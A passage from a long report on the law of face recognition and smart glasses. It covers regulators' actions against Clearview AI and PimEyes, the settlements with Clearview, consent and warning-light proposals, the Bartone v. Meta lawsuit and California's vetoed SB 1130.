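- The ban doesn't apply if no AI is involved in the scraping. A company could try to split the work, with a simple program copying every picture and a separate one finding the faces, although a regulator would probably treat the two as one system.
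- Collections used only to train or test AI are exempt if they don't identify the people in them.

The guidelines are not binding, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* points out, and courts may read the article differently. A January 2026 opinion on matching faces against the internet, by the research service of Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, described some scenarios in which the ban might allow such a database, according to a Bundestag paper.

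### What regulators have done about PimEyes

European regulators have ruled against Clearview several times, but PimEyes, the service that a private wearer can actually use, has had much less trouble.

In July 2020 someone complained about PimEyes to Hamburg's data protection authority. According to *No action taken against PimEyes*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, the authority took more than five years to decide. It concluded that PimEyes had probably acted unlawfully and should have answered the complainant's requests for access and deletion. It then sent the company an "information letter" and took no further measures, on the grounds that PimEyes was based in Dubai and did not reply. The complainant sued the authority in April 2026 with noyb's support, so this is one side's account. The same authority has been far more active against Meta's glasses, and Meta, unlike PimEyes, replies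 to it.

The authority in Baden-Württemberg, another German state, opened its own proceedings in 2021 and later told Biometric Update that they were on hold. Britain's ICO opened a case in 2022 after a complaint from the campaign group Big Brother Watch, and eventually dropped it. The ICO is still arguing with Clearview over whether the company monitors people's behaviour (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

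The AI Act's ban has not changed this. Germany had no agency to enforce it until the summer of 2026, when the government gave the job to the Federal Network Agency. By October the agency had received one complaint about PimEyes, and it told Koever that it does not comment on current or planned proceedings. It could open an investigation without more complaints.

People who don't want to appear in the results can use an opt-out form on PimEyes' website. FacePrivacy AI's *How to Remove Your Face from PimEyes* says the process is free but slow, requires a government identity document and often ends in rejection. The guide is a vendor's blog post, so it may exaggerate the difficulty. It also warns that opting out doesn't stop PimEyes from indexing the person again. Any such scheme has this weakness, because to recognise new pictures of someone who has opted out, a company must keep a faceprint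 of them.

### A platform that already has the photographs

Meta would not need to scrape photographs to build a public-profile gallery, because its members have uploaded the pictures themselves and attached their names. The rules that cause problems for Clearview would affect such a platform quite differently.

| Rule | Company that scrapes | Platform using its members' pictures |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act scraping ban | Applies | Probably doesn't apply |
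| GDPR, Article 9 | No exception fits | Allowed with each member's explicit consent |
| GDPR duty to inform | Hard to meet | Easy for members, hard for others in their pictures |
| BIPA | Consent almost impossible to get | Members can consent electronically |
| Canadian reasonable-purpose test | Clearview failed it | Untested |

The first row is the least certain. The article prohibits a way of collecting pictures, not every large gallery. The Commission describes scraping as extracting content "from different sources" by automated means, and a platform that reads its own servers isn't extracting anything from elsewhere. A passer-by's lawyer could answer that the result is the same searchable gallery, and that the Commission doesn't want the ban circumvented. If Meta copied faces from news sites to fill the gaps, the ban would apply to that part of the gallery. Oddly, a small manufacturer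 would break the law by scraping the same Instagram portraits that Meta could use without scraping.

The GDPR is a much bigger obstacle for Meta. Neither accepting general terms of service nor leaving a default setting on counts as explicit consent to a faceprint. Facebook withdrew Tag Suggestions in Europe in 2012 after a review by the Irish regulator, and asked users to opt in when it brought face recognition back in 2018. A gallery limited to people who opted in would identify far fewer strangers than one that included every public profile.

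In Canada, a platform that used its own members' pictures would avoid one of the commissioners' objections, because it would not be taking them from another website without that site's knowledge, but the others would remain. The platform would still be using a portrait posted for friends for an unrelated purpose, and identification by a stranger could still harm the member. Members' consent might answer the objection about purpose but not necessarily the one about harm, since the law limits a company to reasonable purposes even when people agree.

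A free-speech defence would be no stronger or weaker for Meta than for Clearview. The Chicago judge's reasoning concerned the making of faceprints, not how Clearview got the pictures, so a platform could display its members' photos but would still need their consent to make faceprints from them.

None of these consents would cover a friend in the background of a member's picture, a passer-by with no account, or a member who refused, whose face the glasses would still have to scan in the street.

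## What happened after the rulings: jurisdiction, fines and settlements

European regulators have fined Clearview AI about €100 million for scraping photographs and making faceprints from them without a legal basis. There is no public sign that the company has paid any of it. Clearview's record is the best available evidence of what happens after a ruling, because so many authorities have acted against the company over the same conduct.

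### Fines and deletion orders

| Authority | Decision | Fine | Order | Paid? | Obeyed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2021 | None | Stop collecting and delete | No fine | Not publicly confirmed; regulator took no further action |
| British Columbia | December 2021 | None | Make best efforts to stop and delete | No fine | Still in dispute |
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop and delete | No, as of mid-2025 | No, as of mid-2025 |
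| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million | Stop and delete | Not due during appeals | Not due during appeals |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop and delete | No sign of it | Apparently not |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Stop and delete within two months | No sign of it | No |
| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million | Penalty for ignoring the 2022 order | No sign of it | No |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete one complainant's data | No fine | Not publicly confirmed |
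| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Stop, or pay up to €5.1 million more | No sign of it | Apparently not |

The French, Greek, Italian and Dutch fines add up to €95.7 million, or just over €100 million with the full extra Dutch penalty. Clearview never challenged these decisions and ignores them, according to noyb, which has campaigned against the company since 2021. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US* reports that in mid-2025, three years after making its decision, Italy's regulator was still working with American authorities to notify Clearview of it. No payment or large-scale deletion in Europe appears to have followed in 2026.

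In France, the CNIL gave Clearview two months to comply and threatened a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. When the company sent no proof that it had complied, the CNIL demanded €5.2 million, equal to 52 days at that rate, on top of a debt the company was already not paying.

Clearview can ignore these fines because it is based in New York and has no office in the EU. Italy can seize a bank account in Milan, but it would need an American court's help to seize one in New York, and American courts traditionally refuse to collect other countries' fines. They are more willing to enforce foreign judgments that award compensation to a private person. A European who won damages from Clearview might therefore have a better chance of collecting €5,000 than a regulator has of collecting €20 million, though the American court would first consider whether the European court had jurisdiction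 over the company.

Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using the service. Unlike Clearview, the police could not ignore a Swedish regulator. Clearview left the Canadian market in 2020 while the privacy commissioners were investigating it. These outcomes protect people in both countries from searches by their own police, but their faces can stay in the database, where police elsewhere can search them.

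### How far British law reaches

Britain is the only European country where Clearview has challenged its fine in court. The ICO fined the company £7,552,800 in May 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. Clearview had run a small trial with British clients, who made 721 searches between June 2019 and March 2020, but by 2022 all its clients were abroad. The company argued that British data protection law therefore did not apply to it.

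The argument raises issues of territorial and material scope, meaning where the law applies and which activities it covers. The UK's version of the GDPR covers a company with no base in the country if its processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people there. The GDPR does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, so the tribunals had to decide whether this exempted a private company serving foreign police.

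The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator, ruled in October 2023. The Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) sets out the reasoning behind that ruling. The First-tier judges suggested that a description of behaviour contains a verb, so smoking, driving a car or being in a particular place is behaviour, but someone's height or name is not. They found that Clearview's clients monitored behaviour, because police use the search results to work out what suspects do and where to catch them. They found that Clearview itself did not, because turning faces into numbers and sorting them reveals nothing about what anyone is doing.

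Clearview's work was nevertheless related to its clients' monitoring, and the tribunal held that this was enough to bring it within the law's territorial scope. Otherwise a company could avoid the law by having one firm collect the data and another do the monitoring. But the ICO lost the case on material scope, because the tribunal held that the law did not cover the policing and security work of foreign governments, or Clearview's processing for them.

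The First-tier Tribunal then refused the ICO permission to appeal, but the Upper Tribunal granted it in January 2025, according to the ICO's *Information Commissioner seeks permission to appeal Clearview AI Inc ruling* (2023), a notice the regulator kept updating.

In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed the result, holding that the exemption covers only activities that EU member states have kept under their own control, such as national security. Clearview is a private company selling a service, even when its customers are governments. The earlier finding that all its clients were performing state functions was also too vague because some were private firms, as the law firm Ashfords points out in *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026).

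The Upper Tribunal went further than the lower tribunal, holding that Clearview itself monitors people. The judges compared its database to a security camera, which monitors people from the moment it starts recording, even if nobody ever looks at the footage. Clearview keeps collecting pictures of the same people at different times and places, sometimes drinking or attending a match, and stores the pictures so that clients can study them later.

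The comparison works well for a file of 40 pictures of one man, but less well for a gallery that contains only a name and a passport-style portrait of each person, since these reveal almost nothing about what the person does. The First-tier Tribunal had said that identifying someone would not, on its own, amount to monitoring their behaviour. A foreign company that sent wearers in Manchester only a stranger's name could therefore try to argue that it was not monitoring behaviour. That argument would be harder to make if the company also recorded where each search took place, because the tribunal counted a person's location as behaviour.

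Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The court appears not to have given judgment by early December. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes three grounds of appeal, using the written argument of Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the ICO. Clearview disputes that it monitors behaviour, that its processing is related to its clients' monitoring, and that the law covers services to foreign states. Privacy International argues that the whole appeal fails if Clearview loses on the first ground.

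The third ground would do little to help PimEyes or a company that identified strangers for smart glasses wearers, because their customers are members of the public. The other two grounds could matter to any foreign face search company.

Even if the ICO wins, the case will go back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the rules. The tribunals have spent four and a half years on whether the rules apply. After three and a half years, barristers at 5 Essex Chambers wrote in *The Data Brief* that the delay showed how hard it is to regulate global technology companies. If the ICO also won at the First-tier Tribunal, it would face the same problem as the Italians, because it would have to collect the money from a company with no assets in Britain.

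### Pursuing the people in charge

A company can stay out of Europe more easily than its executives can. When the Dutch authority announced its fine in September 2024, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said the authority would investigate whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. In his view, directors are liable if they know their company is violating the GDPR, have the power to stop it and choose not to. The authority does not appear to have announced a result.

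In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and Austria has done so for some violations. A conviction could mean up to a year in prison. Prosecutors can also use cross-border procedures that data protection authorities lack, and Max Schrems, noyb's founder, said these are used even for stolen bikes. A manager who took a holiday in Europe might therefore be at risk.

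However, the Austrian offence is narrower than the GDPR. It requires intent to profit unlawfully or to harm someone, and the person concerned must have an interest in keeping the data secret. Clearview would reply that nobody has such an interest in a picture on a public website. Prosecutors could answer, as the regulators did, that the faceprint was never public. They do not appear to have brought charges yet, and the threat may have little effect on executives who are content to stay in the United States.

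### The ban on private customers

Clearview could not ignore a Chicago court so easily, and in May 2022 it settled the ACLU's lawsuit under BIPA. The company accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies and individuals access to its database. It also agreed not to serve any customers in Illinois, including the state's police, for five years, and to let Illinois residents opt out of search results.

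Clearview seems to have kept to the ban. Hamilton (2026), writing for the Seventh Circuit in *In re Clearview AI*, noted that Clearview's only customers since the settlement, if not earlier, have been government agencies and their contractors. The ban matters for smart glasses because without it, an app developer could pay Clearview for access and let wearers search its database.

But the ban had little effect on Clearview, because its main business was police work and it had already said in 2020 that it was ending its contracts with private companies. The ACLU gave up trying to stop that police work outside Illinois, so ICE and other federal agencies can still search for people who never agreed to be in the database. The agreement also does not bind PimEyes, which serves the kind of private customers that Clearview gave up.

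### A share of Clearview instead of cash

A separate class action sought money for everyone in the United States whose face was in Clearview's database, but the company did not have enough to pay them. If a court had awarded $1,000 each to just one million people in Illinois, the total would have been $1 billion, more than four times Clearview's estimated value of $225 million in January 2024. The retired judge who mediated the settlement talks said the company could not pay even tens of millions of dollars.

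The two sides therefore agreed on a payment worth 23% of the company, due if Clearview merged, was sold or listed its shares on a stock exchange. At the 2024 valuation of $225 million, this was worth $51.75 million. The percentage would shrink if Clearview raised money by issuing new shares. For example, if new investors received a fifth of the company this way, the victims' percentage would fall to 18.4%.

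The settlement gave ten shares of this money to each person in Illinois, five to each person in California, New York or Virginia, and one to everybody else. Suppose that a million people had claimed, 100,000 of them in Illinois, 200,000 in the other three states and 700,000 elsewhere:

- Total shares: 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 + 700,000 = 2.7 million
- Value of one share: $51.75 million / 2.7 million ≈ $19
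- Payment per person before lawyers' fees: about $192 in Illinois, $96 in the other three states and $19 elsewhere

Since Clearview might never be sold, a court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake to an investor. Until the end of September 2027, he could also demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval in March 2025. To match the stake's supposed value of $51.75 million, Clearview would have needed revenue of about $304 million in two and a half years, or roughly $120 million a year. Its contract with ICE was worth $9.2 million in total, so the cash option would probably have paid much less.

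Two members of the class, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, objected that the victims would profit from the growth of the business that had wronged them, receiving more money as Clearview collected more faces and sold more searches. They quoted Schaack's *Injury Equity* (2025) on the risk of such settlements "transforming victims into shareholders". The attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia supported the appeal, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits*. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that they wanted an order to stop Clearview from using class members' faceprints, or at least a way for everyone in the class to opt out.

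The settlement's defenders replied that the alternative was bankruptcy, which might have left the victims with nothing. Hamilton largely accepted this. He added that the ACLU agreement had already secured much of what a court order could achieve under BIPA, and that the objectors had not named a statute that Clearview's current business clearly violated. He thought it was for legislators to weigh the harm the database does against the crimes it helps to solve.

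This suits someone who wants money, but many people in the database would probably prefer to be removed from it, and a $19 payment does not remove them. All eight original class representatives refused the deal. According to their former lawyers, the representatives' own attorneys proposed alternatives that included settling for a court order alone and continuing the case until Clearview went bankrupt. Bankruptcy might not have helped either, because creditors could have sold the faceprints to another company, a worry that Pay By Touch's collapse had also raised in Illinois.

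The Seventh Circuit threw out the settlement on 13 July 2026 because some of the people it covered had no representative, not because of the stake. The lawyers had replaced all eight representatives with four new ones, which the court called a potential "red flag". All four came from states where each person would receive five or ten shares, and nobody had negotiated for the people who would get only one. The court held that a difference between states might well be fair, but that it could not judge the ratio when the people who would get less were unrepresented.

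The case has gone back to the trial judge, and the two sides can negotiate a similar deal with proper representation. They do not appear to have reached a new settlement by early December. The class has therefore received nothing from Clearview almost seven years after the first lawsuits.

### Deleting people whose location is unknown

A company willing to obey a British or Italian deletion order would still have trouble deciding whose data to delete. Clearview's database has no field for nationality or place of residence. Some image files record where the photograph was taken, but social media sites usually remove this information on upload. After searching 3 billion of its images, Clearview estimated in January 2022 that 2% had location data.

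Where a photo was taken is also a poor guide to where the person in it lives. A filter for pictures taken in Italy would catch an American tourist in Rome and miss an Italian student in Boston. Web addresses ending in ".it" and captions in Italian would help, but they would miss an Italian woman who appears in a friend's uncaptioned holiday album on an American website.

Clearview can delete a particular person's images by searching with her photograph and removing the matches. This works for the Austrian complainant, but doing the same for everyone in Italy would require a photograph of each person. Clearview would also have to keep their faceprints, as an opt-out scheme does, or its crawler would soon collect images of the same people again. In 2022 the company estimated that it was adding 75 million images a day.

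The remaining option is to delete every face that might belong to someone in Italy, which could mean most of the database. Burt reports that Clearview has argued in the British case that a deletion order could end its business. That may well be true, but it is a weak excuse, because the company chose to collect billions of faces without recording whose they were. The law would protect people very little if building a database carelessly made it harder to regulate.

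Clearview has also shown that it can partly exclude people from a particular place. After the ACLU agreement, it blocked searches of photographs whose data placed them in Illinois. It stopped making faceprints from new pictures that had Illinois location data, came from servers with Illinois internet addresses, or appeared on websites with words such as "Chicago" in their address. These filters must miss many people, given the 2% figure, but nothing technical prevents Clearview from doing the same for Italy. British Columbia's order requires only "best efforts", which is more realistic than demanding complete deletion, but a regulator would find it harder to prove a breach.

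### Why Clearview obeyed some orders and not others

For Clearview, the size of a fine seems to matter far less than whether anyone can collect it, though one company's record cannot prove which kinds of enforcement work. Clearview has complied where a court could reach its assets. In the United States, it has offered opt-outs where new state privacy laws required them, as in California and Virginia, or stopped doing business in a state. It has ignored much larger demands from Europe.

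A private right to sue led to the ACLU agreement, which protects people far beyond Illinois. It has been much less useful for getting money from Clearview, which is worth very little compared with the number of people it owes. Facebook could pay $650 million under the same law. A right to sue is therefore most powerful against a rich company, although a poor one may still accept limits on its business.

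Whether a company complies also depends on the kind of order. A ban on selling to one class of customers loses the company only those customers, and outsiders can check compliance by looking for contracts or trying to buy access. An order to delete data threatens the whole product, and the deletion takes place on servers that nobody outside can inspect. Clearview obeyed the customer ban, which cost it little and which outsiders could check. It might have resisted a ban on police customers much harder, even if an American court had ordered it.

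A ruling would be much easier to enforce against a large manufacturer of smart glasses than against Clearview. Meta has a subsidiary in Ireland, revenue across Europe and a French-Italian partner that makes and sells the glasses. Under the GDPR it could be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, which would be several billion euros. It would probably spend years appealing, as it has with earlier fines, but it could not ignore the decision. A court could also stop shops from selling the glasses, which would take effect much sooner than a fine. A regulator could check compliance with a ban on identifying strangers by buying a pair and analysing the app, as Buchodi did with NameTag.

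Enforcing the law against a small anonymous app is at least as hard as enforcing it against Clearview in Europe. If a developer released an app that sends pictures from the glasses to a face search engine, and gave no real name, a passer-by would not know whom to sue and a regulator would not know where to send a fine. Like most wearers, the developer might also have too little money to be worth suing.

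The app still depends on companies that are easier to find. Apple and Google can remove it from their app stores, a payment company can stop processing its subscriptions, and the manufacturer can cut off its access to the camera. A regulator would do better to start with them than to spend five years writing to the developer. These companies have less control over an app that wearers install from a website and use for free.

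## Whether passers-by can consent or be warned

Consent and warnings are supposed to let a passer-by refuse or move away before the glasses identify her, whereas fines and deletion orders come after a company has collected the faces. Under the GDPR, consent must be informed, freely given, specific to a purpose and as easy to withdraw as to give. For face recognition, it must also be explicit. Illinois requires a written release.

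Under the GDPR, a passer-by can consent only if she knows that the glasses are about to identify her and who is responsible. She must be able to refuse without having to leave, for example by getting off a train. She must also agree to a particular use, such as reminding a colleague of her name, and know whom to contact if she changes her mind. Walking past someone in smart glasses is not consent, even if she has noticed the glasses, because the GDPR does not treat silence or inactivity as agreement.

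### Five ways to ask for consent

A gallery that people join by choice can meet all these conditions for its members. Someone can read about it at home, without a stranger waiting for an answer, and delete her entry later. Its purpose must be defined carefully, because a woman who lets her friends' glasses recognise her has not agreed to let anyone on a train do it. Many people do agree when a company asks, and by 2021 more than a third of Facebook's daily users had turned on its face recognition setting. But glasses that recognise members still have to examine the faces of people who haven't joined.

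A company could instead enrol everyone by default and remove those who object. It can fairly argue that an opt-in gallery leaves out many people who wouldn't have minded, because most people never change a setting. But for the same reason, staying in an opt-out gallery is little evidence of what someone wants. They may never have heard of it, and without an account they have no setting to change. They would have to find every company that holds their photograph and object to each one separately.

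Asking for consent at each encounter works well for new acquaintances. A man with face blindness who has just met a colleague can ask whether his glasses may remember her, and she can refuse. Asking makes little sense for strangers, because a wearer close enough to ask for permission could ask for their name instead. Asking 1,000 passers-by would take almost three hours at ten seconds each. Refusing in person is also harder than leaving a box unticked, especially if the wearer is the person's manager or a police officer. Anyone who wanted to withdraw consent later would need to know who the wearer was.

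In 2014, Tamara Denning and colleagues at the University of Washington interviewed 31 people in cafés where a researcher was wearing mock augmented reality glasses. Most were indifferent or negative about the device, and some wanted the wearer to ask permission before recording or wanted a way to block it. In a 2023 paper, Joseph O'Hagan and colleagues reported an online survey of 102 people, who wanted different amounts of notice and control depending on what the headset was doing and how well they knew the wearer. Both samples are small, and people in 2014 had seen very few such glasses, but the findings suggest a single rule for every use would not match what passers-by want.

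A phone could also broadcast "do not recognise me" by radio. The glasses could then detect that somebody nearby had refused, but could not identify which face was theirs. The safest response would be to switch off recognition whenever anyone in range refuses. Suppose 5% of people did so, independently of each other. In a carriage with 50 other passengers, the chance that at least one had refused would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, so recognition would hardly ever work on a train. This would protect passengers very well, but no manufacturer is likely to choose a design that disables the feature so often.

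The alternative is to find out which face belongs to the person who refused. In 2016 Paarijaat Aditya and colleagues built I-Pic, a system that did this for phone cameras. Nearby phones broadcast their owners' preferences. The camera phone compared faceprints with them in encrypted form, so that neither phone revealed its own to the other, and then blurred the people who didn't want to appear. The system still computed a faceprint of everyone in the picture.

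Passers-by could refuse face recognition by wearing a visible badge, which software can spot without measuring their faces. But people who want privacy would have to wear a label saying so, and most would forget it or refuse. A badge or signal that gives consent is fairer, because people who do nothing are not scanned. It also makes face recognition almost unnecessary, because someone willing to be recognised could have her phone send her name. Both approaches depend on the manufacturer honouring the signal, which is not guaranteed. Clearview, for example, kept scraping photos after the largest websites had told it to stop.

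Companies often leave it to the wearer to get consent. LexisNexis reports that a Meta spokesperson told WIRED that users are responsible for complying with the law. Ring similarly leaves doorbell owners to deal with their visitors. A wearer can pass on consent that someone has given, but cannot consent for a stranger. A parent can usually consent for a young child, though not for the child's classmates. *Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026), a note from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, argues that privacy law will keep neglecting the people around the wearer as long as it consists mainly of informing the buyer.

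### Scanning people to learn whether they agreed

Consent can settle who is in the gallery, but the software still has to measure the faces of people who haven't consented. Suppose a man enters a carriage with 60 passengers, three of them friends who have agreed to be in his gallery. To identify those three, his glasses have to compute faceprints for all 60 passengers, including the 57 who haven't agreed. A list of people who had refused would have the same defect, because the glasses would have to scan a woman's face to find out that she was on it.

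Manufacturers can answer that the glasses delete the other 57 faceprints within a fraction of a second. Whether that is enough depends on what the law is meant to prevent.

If the aim is to stop anyone from learning or keeping something about a passer-by, instant deletion largely achieves it. The US Supreme Court used somewhat similar reasoning in 2005, when it held that a police dog's sniff of a car during a lawful traffic stop was not a search, because the sniff could reveal only illegal drugs. A wearer whose scan reveals only whether his friends are present learns nothing about the other passengers except that they are not his friends.

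Other courts have objected to the check itself. Germany's Constitutional Court first held, in 2008, that police cameras that read number plates did not interfere with drivers' rights if the system found no match and deleted their plates at once. It reversed itself in 2018, reasoning that the police were deliberately checking everyone to find a few. England's High Court applied similar reasoning to faces in 2019, after Ed Bridges challenged the use of face recognition on crowds in Cardiff. The police software deleted the faceprints of people who matched nobody, but the judges held that it had still processed sensitive data about each of them.

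Those cases concern the state, and a man looking for his friends is much less threatening than police looking for suspects. But the EDPB reached the same conclusion for private companies in its example of the hotel that scans every guest to find its VIPs. Japan's regulator is less strict. The G7 compendium describes its advice on advertising screens that photograph people and choose an advert by their estimated age or sex. The company must state this purpose and tell the public about it, even if the screen deletes the picture immediately. The question remains open in Illinois.

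Deleting unmatched faces is a persuasive answer for a blind woman with 20 friends in her gallery. It is a poor one for a gallery of public profiles, because the glasses would match most people in the carriage and delete very little. In either case, deletion addresses the objection about harm, not the lack of consent. A legislature could reasonably decide that a momentary scan is harmless enough to allow without permission, perhaps only for small personal galleries, but the 57 passengers would still not have agreed to it. They also have no way to check that the glasses delete their faces. The code in Meta's app kept the faces it could not name, and passengers across the aisle could not tell that design from one that deletes them.

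Designers can reduce the number of scans without identifying anyone. BystandAR, a system that Matthew Corbett and colleagues presented in 2023, uses the wearer's eye movements and voice to work out whom the wearer is interacting with, and hides everyone else in the camera's view. In a study with 16 participants, it protected about 98% of bystanders while leaving about 96% of the people the wearer was talking to visible. Glasses could use the same method to decide whose faceprint to compute. Most people in a train carriage would then not be scanned, but the system would be most likely to scan a woman the wearer was staring at.

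### Bartone v. Meta and consent to later uses

Someone who agrees to be recorded may not have agreed to everything later done with the footage. This argument is now before a federal court in California, where Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu, who had bought Meta's glasses, sued Meta and Luxottica of America in March 2026. They allege that advertising such as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" misled buyers, because contractors in Kenya were watching footage from the glasses and labelling it to train AI. Swedish newspapers had reported that the footage included people undressing and using the toilet.

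The original claims were mostly about false advertising and broken contracts, which are of little use to someone who never bought the glasses. Hong (2026) reports in *'Feeding the beast'* that the plaintiffs amended the complaint on 31 August to add people whom wearers had recorded without their knowledge. The plaintiffs accept that bystanders might notice the glasses and agree to the recording, but argue that they still "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data", because Meta never told them that it would store the footage or let workers overseas inspect it.

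Meta disputes the allegations and told Hong that it filters the data to help remove identifying information. It has also said that footage stays on the wearer's device unless the wearer shares it, for example by asking the AI assistant about something in view. That responds to the buyers, but a passer-by in the footage does not choose whether it is shared and is not a party to the terms of service that Meta relies on.

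The court has not ruled on any of this. The case is about AI training and human review, but the argument applies easily to identification too. A woman who smiles at a friend's camera has agreed to be photographed, and computing her faceprint goes at least as far beyond that agreement as having a contractor label the photo. European law already requires consent for each purpose. In the United States, the plaintiffs have to fit that principle into older kinds of claim. They may also struggle to show who belongs to the bystander class, since most of these people don't know they were filmed, and searching the footage for them would itself require face recognition.

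### The recording light

If passers-by cannot realistically consent, a warning might give them a chance to object. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer group, argued to California's senators that the sight of a raised phone "creates the possibility of dissent". Wearable cameras remove that cue, so the group wants the law to require a light or sound instead.

On Meta's glasses, the cue is a small white light on the frame. It flashes whenever the wearer takes a photo or video to keep, and the wearer cannot switch it off (Sataua, 2026, *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*). Second-generation models also shut off the camera if they detect that the light is blocked. In July Meta announced further measures to detect tampering, and it says it removes adverts for services that disable the light.

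Those services exist because some wearers will pay for them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a smart glasses bill, *SB 1130* (2026), mentions stickers and hardware modifications sold openly, and quotes Consumer Reports on people who alter the glasses for as little as $60. Meta's countermeasures should stop the crudest methods, but they are less effective against someone willing to open the frame and have no effect on older pairs without the sensor.

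When the first Ray-Ban model came out in 2021, the Irish and Italian authorities asked Facebook, now Meta, to show that its small light worked as a warning. The company made the light larger on the next model. But the 2026 G7 compendium records that some regulators still see a lack of comprehensive field tests.

The limited evidence suggests that people miss the recording light on smart glasses. In January 2026 the BBC found dozens of male influencers who had used Meta's glasses to film women secretly. A video of one woman, Dilara, included her phone number and was viewed 1.3 million times. None of the women who spoke to the BBC had noticed a light. They are not a representative sample, since a woman who notices the light may walk away and never appear in a video. Some of the wearers may also have covered the light.

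In a better-controlled test on laptops in 2015, Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues found that 45% of people working on the computer noticed when the light beside the webcam came on, compared with only 5% of those doing a task on paper in front of it. A light on somebody's glasses is nearer to where people look in conversation, so they may notice it more often at close range, but they will surely notice it less often across a station concourse in sunlight.

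A warning light would be a weak defence against identification even if everyone noticed it. A person who sees the light while being filmed can turn away and keep her later words and movements off the recording. But face recognition may need only one good frame, so the wearer may already have her name by the time she notices the light and understands what it means.

The indicator light can't show passers-by what the software is doing, or give them the details that EU law requires ticket inspectors with body cameras to provide. Manufacturers could add a separate colour for face recognition, but strangers would have to learn what it meant. If the light came on whenever any software analysed the view, an always-on assistant would keep it lit all day, and people would soon stop noticing it.

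### Apps that detect the glasses

The Berlin Group, where privacy regulators work on technology issues, suggested in 2015 that very small devices could alert people nearby by broadcasting a signal instead of showing a light. Smart glasses already do something like this by accident, because the Bluetooth signals they use to connect to a phone can include a code for their manufacturer. Nearby Glasses, a free Android app, scans for the codes of companies that make camera glasses and alerts its user when it detects one.

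The app can help a woman in a changing room decide to leave. However, a virtual reality headset from the same company can also set it off, and it misses glasses that are switched off or not sending a signal at that moment. It cannot identify which of 50 passengers has the glasses. It also protects only people who have heard of the problem, own a suitable phone and keep the app running.

Manufacturers could improve on this by agreeing on a deliberate signal that means "camera on" or "face recognition on", which every phone could understand without a special app. European regulators have recommended that connected devices use random identifiers so that nobody can track their owners, and a phone could receive the warning without learning whose glasses sent it. But someone who modifies a pair to film women secretly would have good reason to turn off the signal too.

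### California's SB 1130

California came close to making warnings compulsory. Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced SB 1130 in February 2026, and both houses passed it at the end of August. GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026) reproduces the final text, which would have done three main things:

- From 2028, nobody could sell a wearable recording device in California without a light, sound or other indicator prominent enough to alert a reasonable person nearby.
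- Disabling the indicator would be a crime, with a fine of up to $1,500, up to a year in jail or both. Selling tools for doing it could bring a civil penalty of up to $2,500.
- Using such a device to capture someone without explicit consent would be a crime in the parts of a business where people reasonably expect privacy, such as a changing room or a doctor's examination room.

The bill exempted disabled people who use assistive technology in daily life from its criminal offences. It did not exempt sellers from their rules, so glasses made for blind buyers would still have needed an indicator light. That seems sensible, because the light would not hinder a blind wearer, while having to get explicit consent before using the glasses in a clinic could make them useless there.

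The bill's duty to warn applied only to "capture", which meant storing sound or video of another person or transmitting it to somebody else. The definition expressly excluded temporary processing, as long as the device neither saved the sound or video nor sent it to anyone else. Glasses could therefore have compared a face with a gallery on the wearer's phone, shown the name and deleted the frame without capturing anything. The warning light could have stayed off throughout, which would have reassured people while the glasses were identifying them.

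The bill would probably have covered a system that sent the frame to a company's server, because "person" in California's criminal law includes a corporation. It would have treated I-XRAY more strictly than NameTag, as BIPA does. It is less clear whether the bill would have covered saved faceprints, since a faceprint is a list of numbers rather than sound or video.

The rule on consent would not have applied in the street either. The committee's analysis opens with male influencers who film women on beaches and in nightlife districts, and it criticises American law for assuming that people have no privacy in public. But a beach is not a place of business, so the bill would have let the influencers keep filming there as long as they did not tamper with the light. Consumer Reports supported SB 1130 but urged legislators to write a separate law on face recognition, which it called a "grave threat".

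The final bill was also weaker than the July version. According to the committee, the July version would have let people sue under existing law for at least $5,000 per violation. The final text ruled out private lawsuits over the new crimes, so a woman filmed in a changing room would have depended on a prosecutor to bring a case. It also said that companies were not liable for those crimes merely because they had made the device or run the service.

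Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. He agreed that reports of invasive uses "demand a legislative response", but thought the bill defined wearable devices too broadly. He wrote that the definition could include smartwatches and cause "significant confusion and unintended consequences". His objection was reasonable, because the definition covered almost anything worn on the body that could record sound or video, apart from ordinary headphones, some workplace headsets and police body cameras. Limiting the bill to devices with cameras could have solved most of the problem.

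His other reason was that California already forbids recording people in private spaces. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, had made the same argument. It is only partly right, because the offence the committee describes applies to a "concealed" camera and to someone who may be undressed, and Consumer Reports doubted that glasses worn in plain view count as concealed. There was also no existing rule requiring a warning light.

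Reyes replied that the bill would have helped the state respond to the technology's rapid growth (Austin, 2026, *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*). The bill passed 57 to 14 in the Assembly and 29 to 10 in the Senate, above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but California's legislators rarely override vetoes. Reyes's office did not tell Sataua whether she would try again.

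### Pennsylvania and Louisiana

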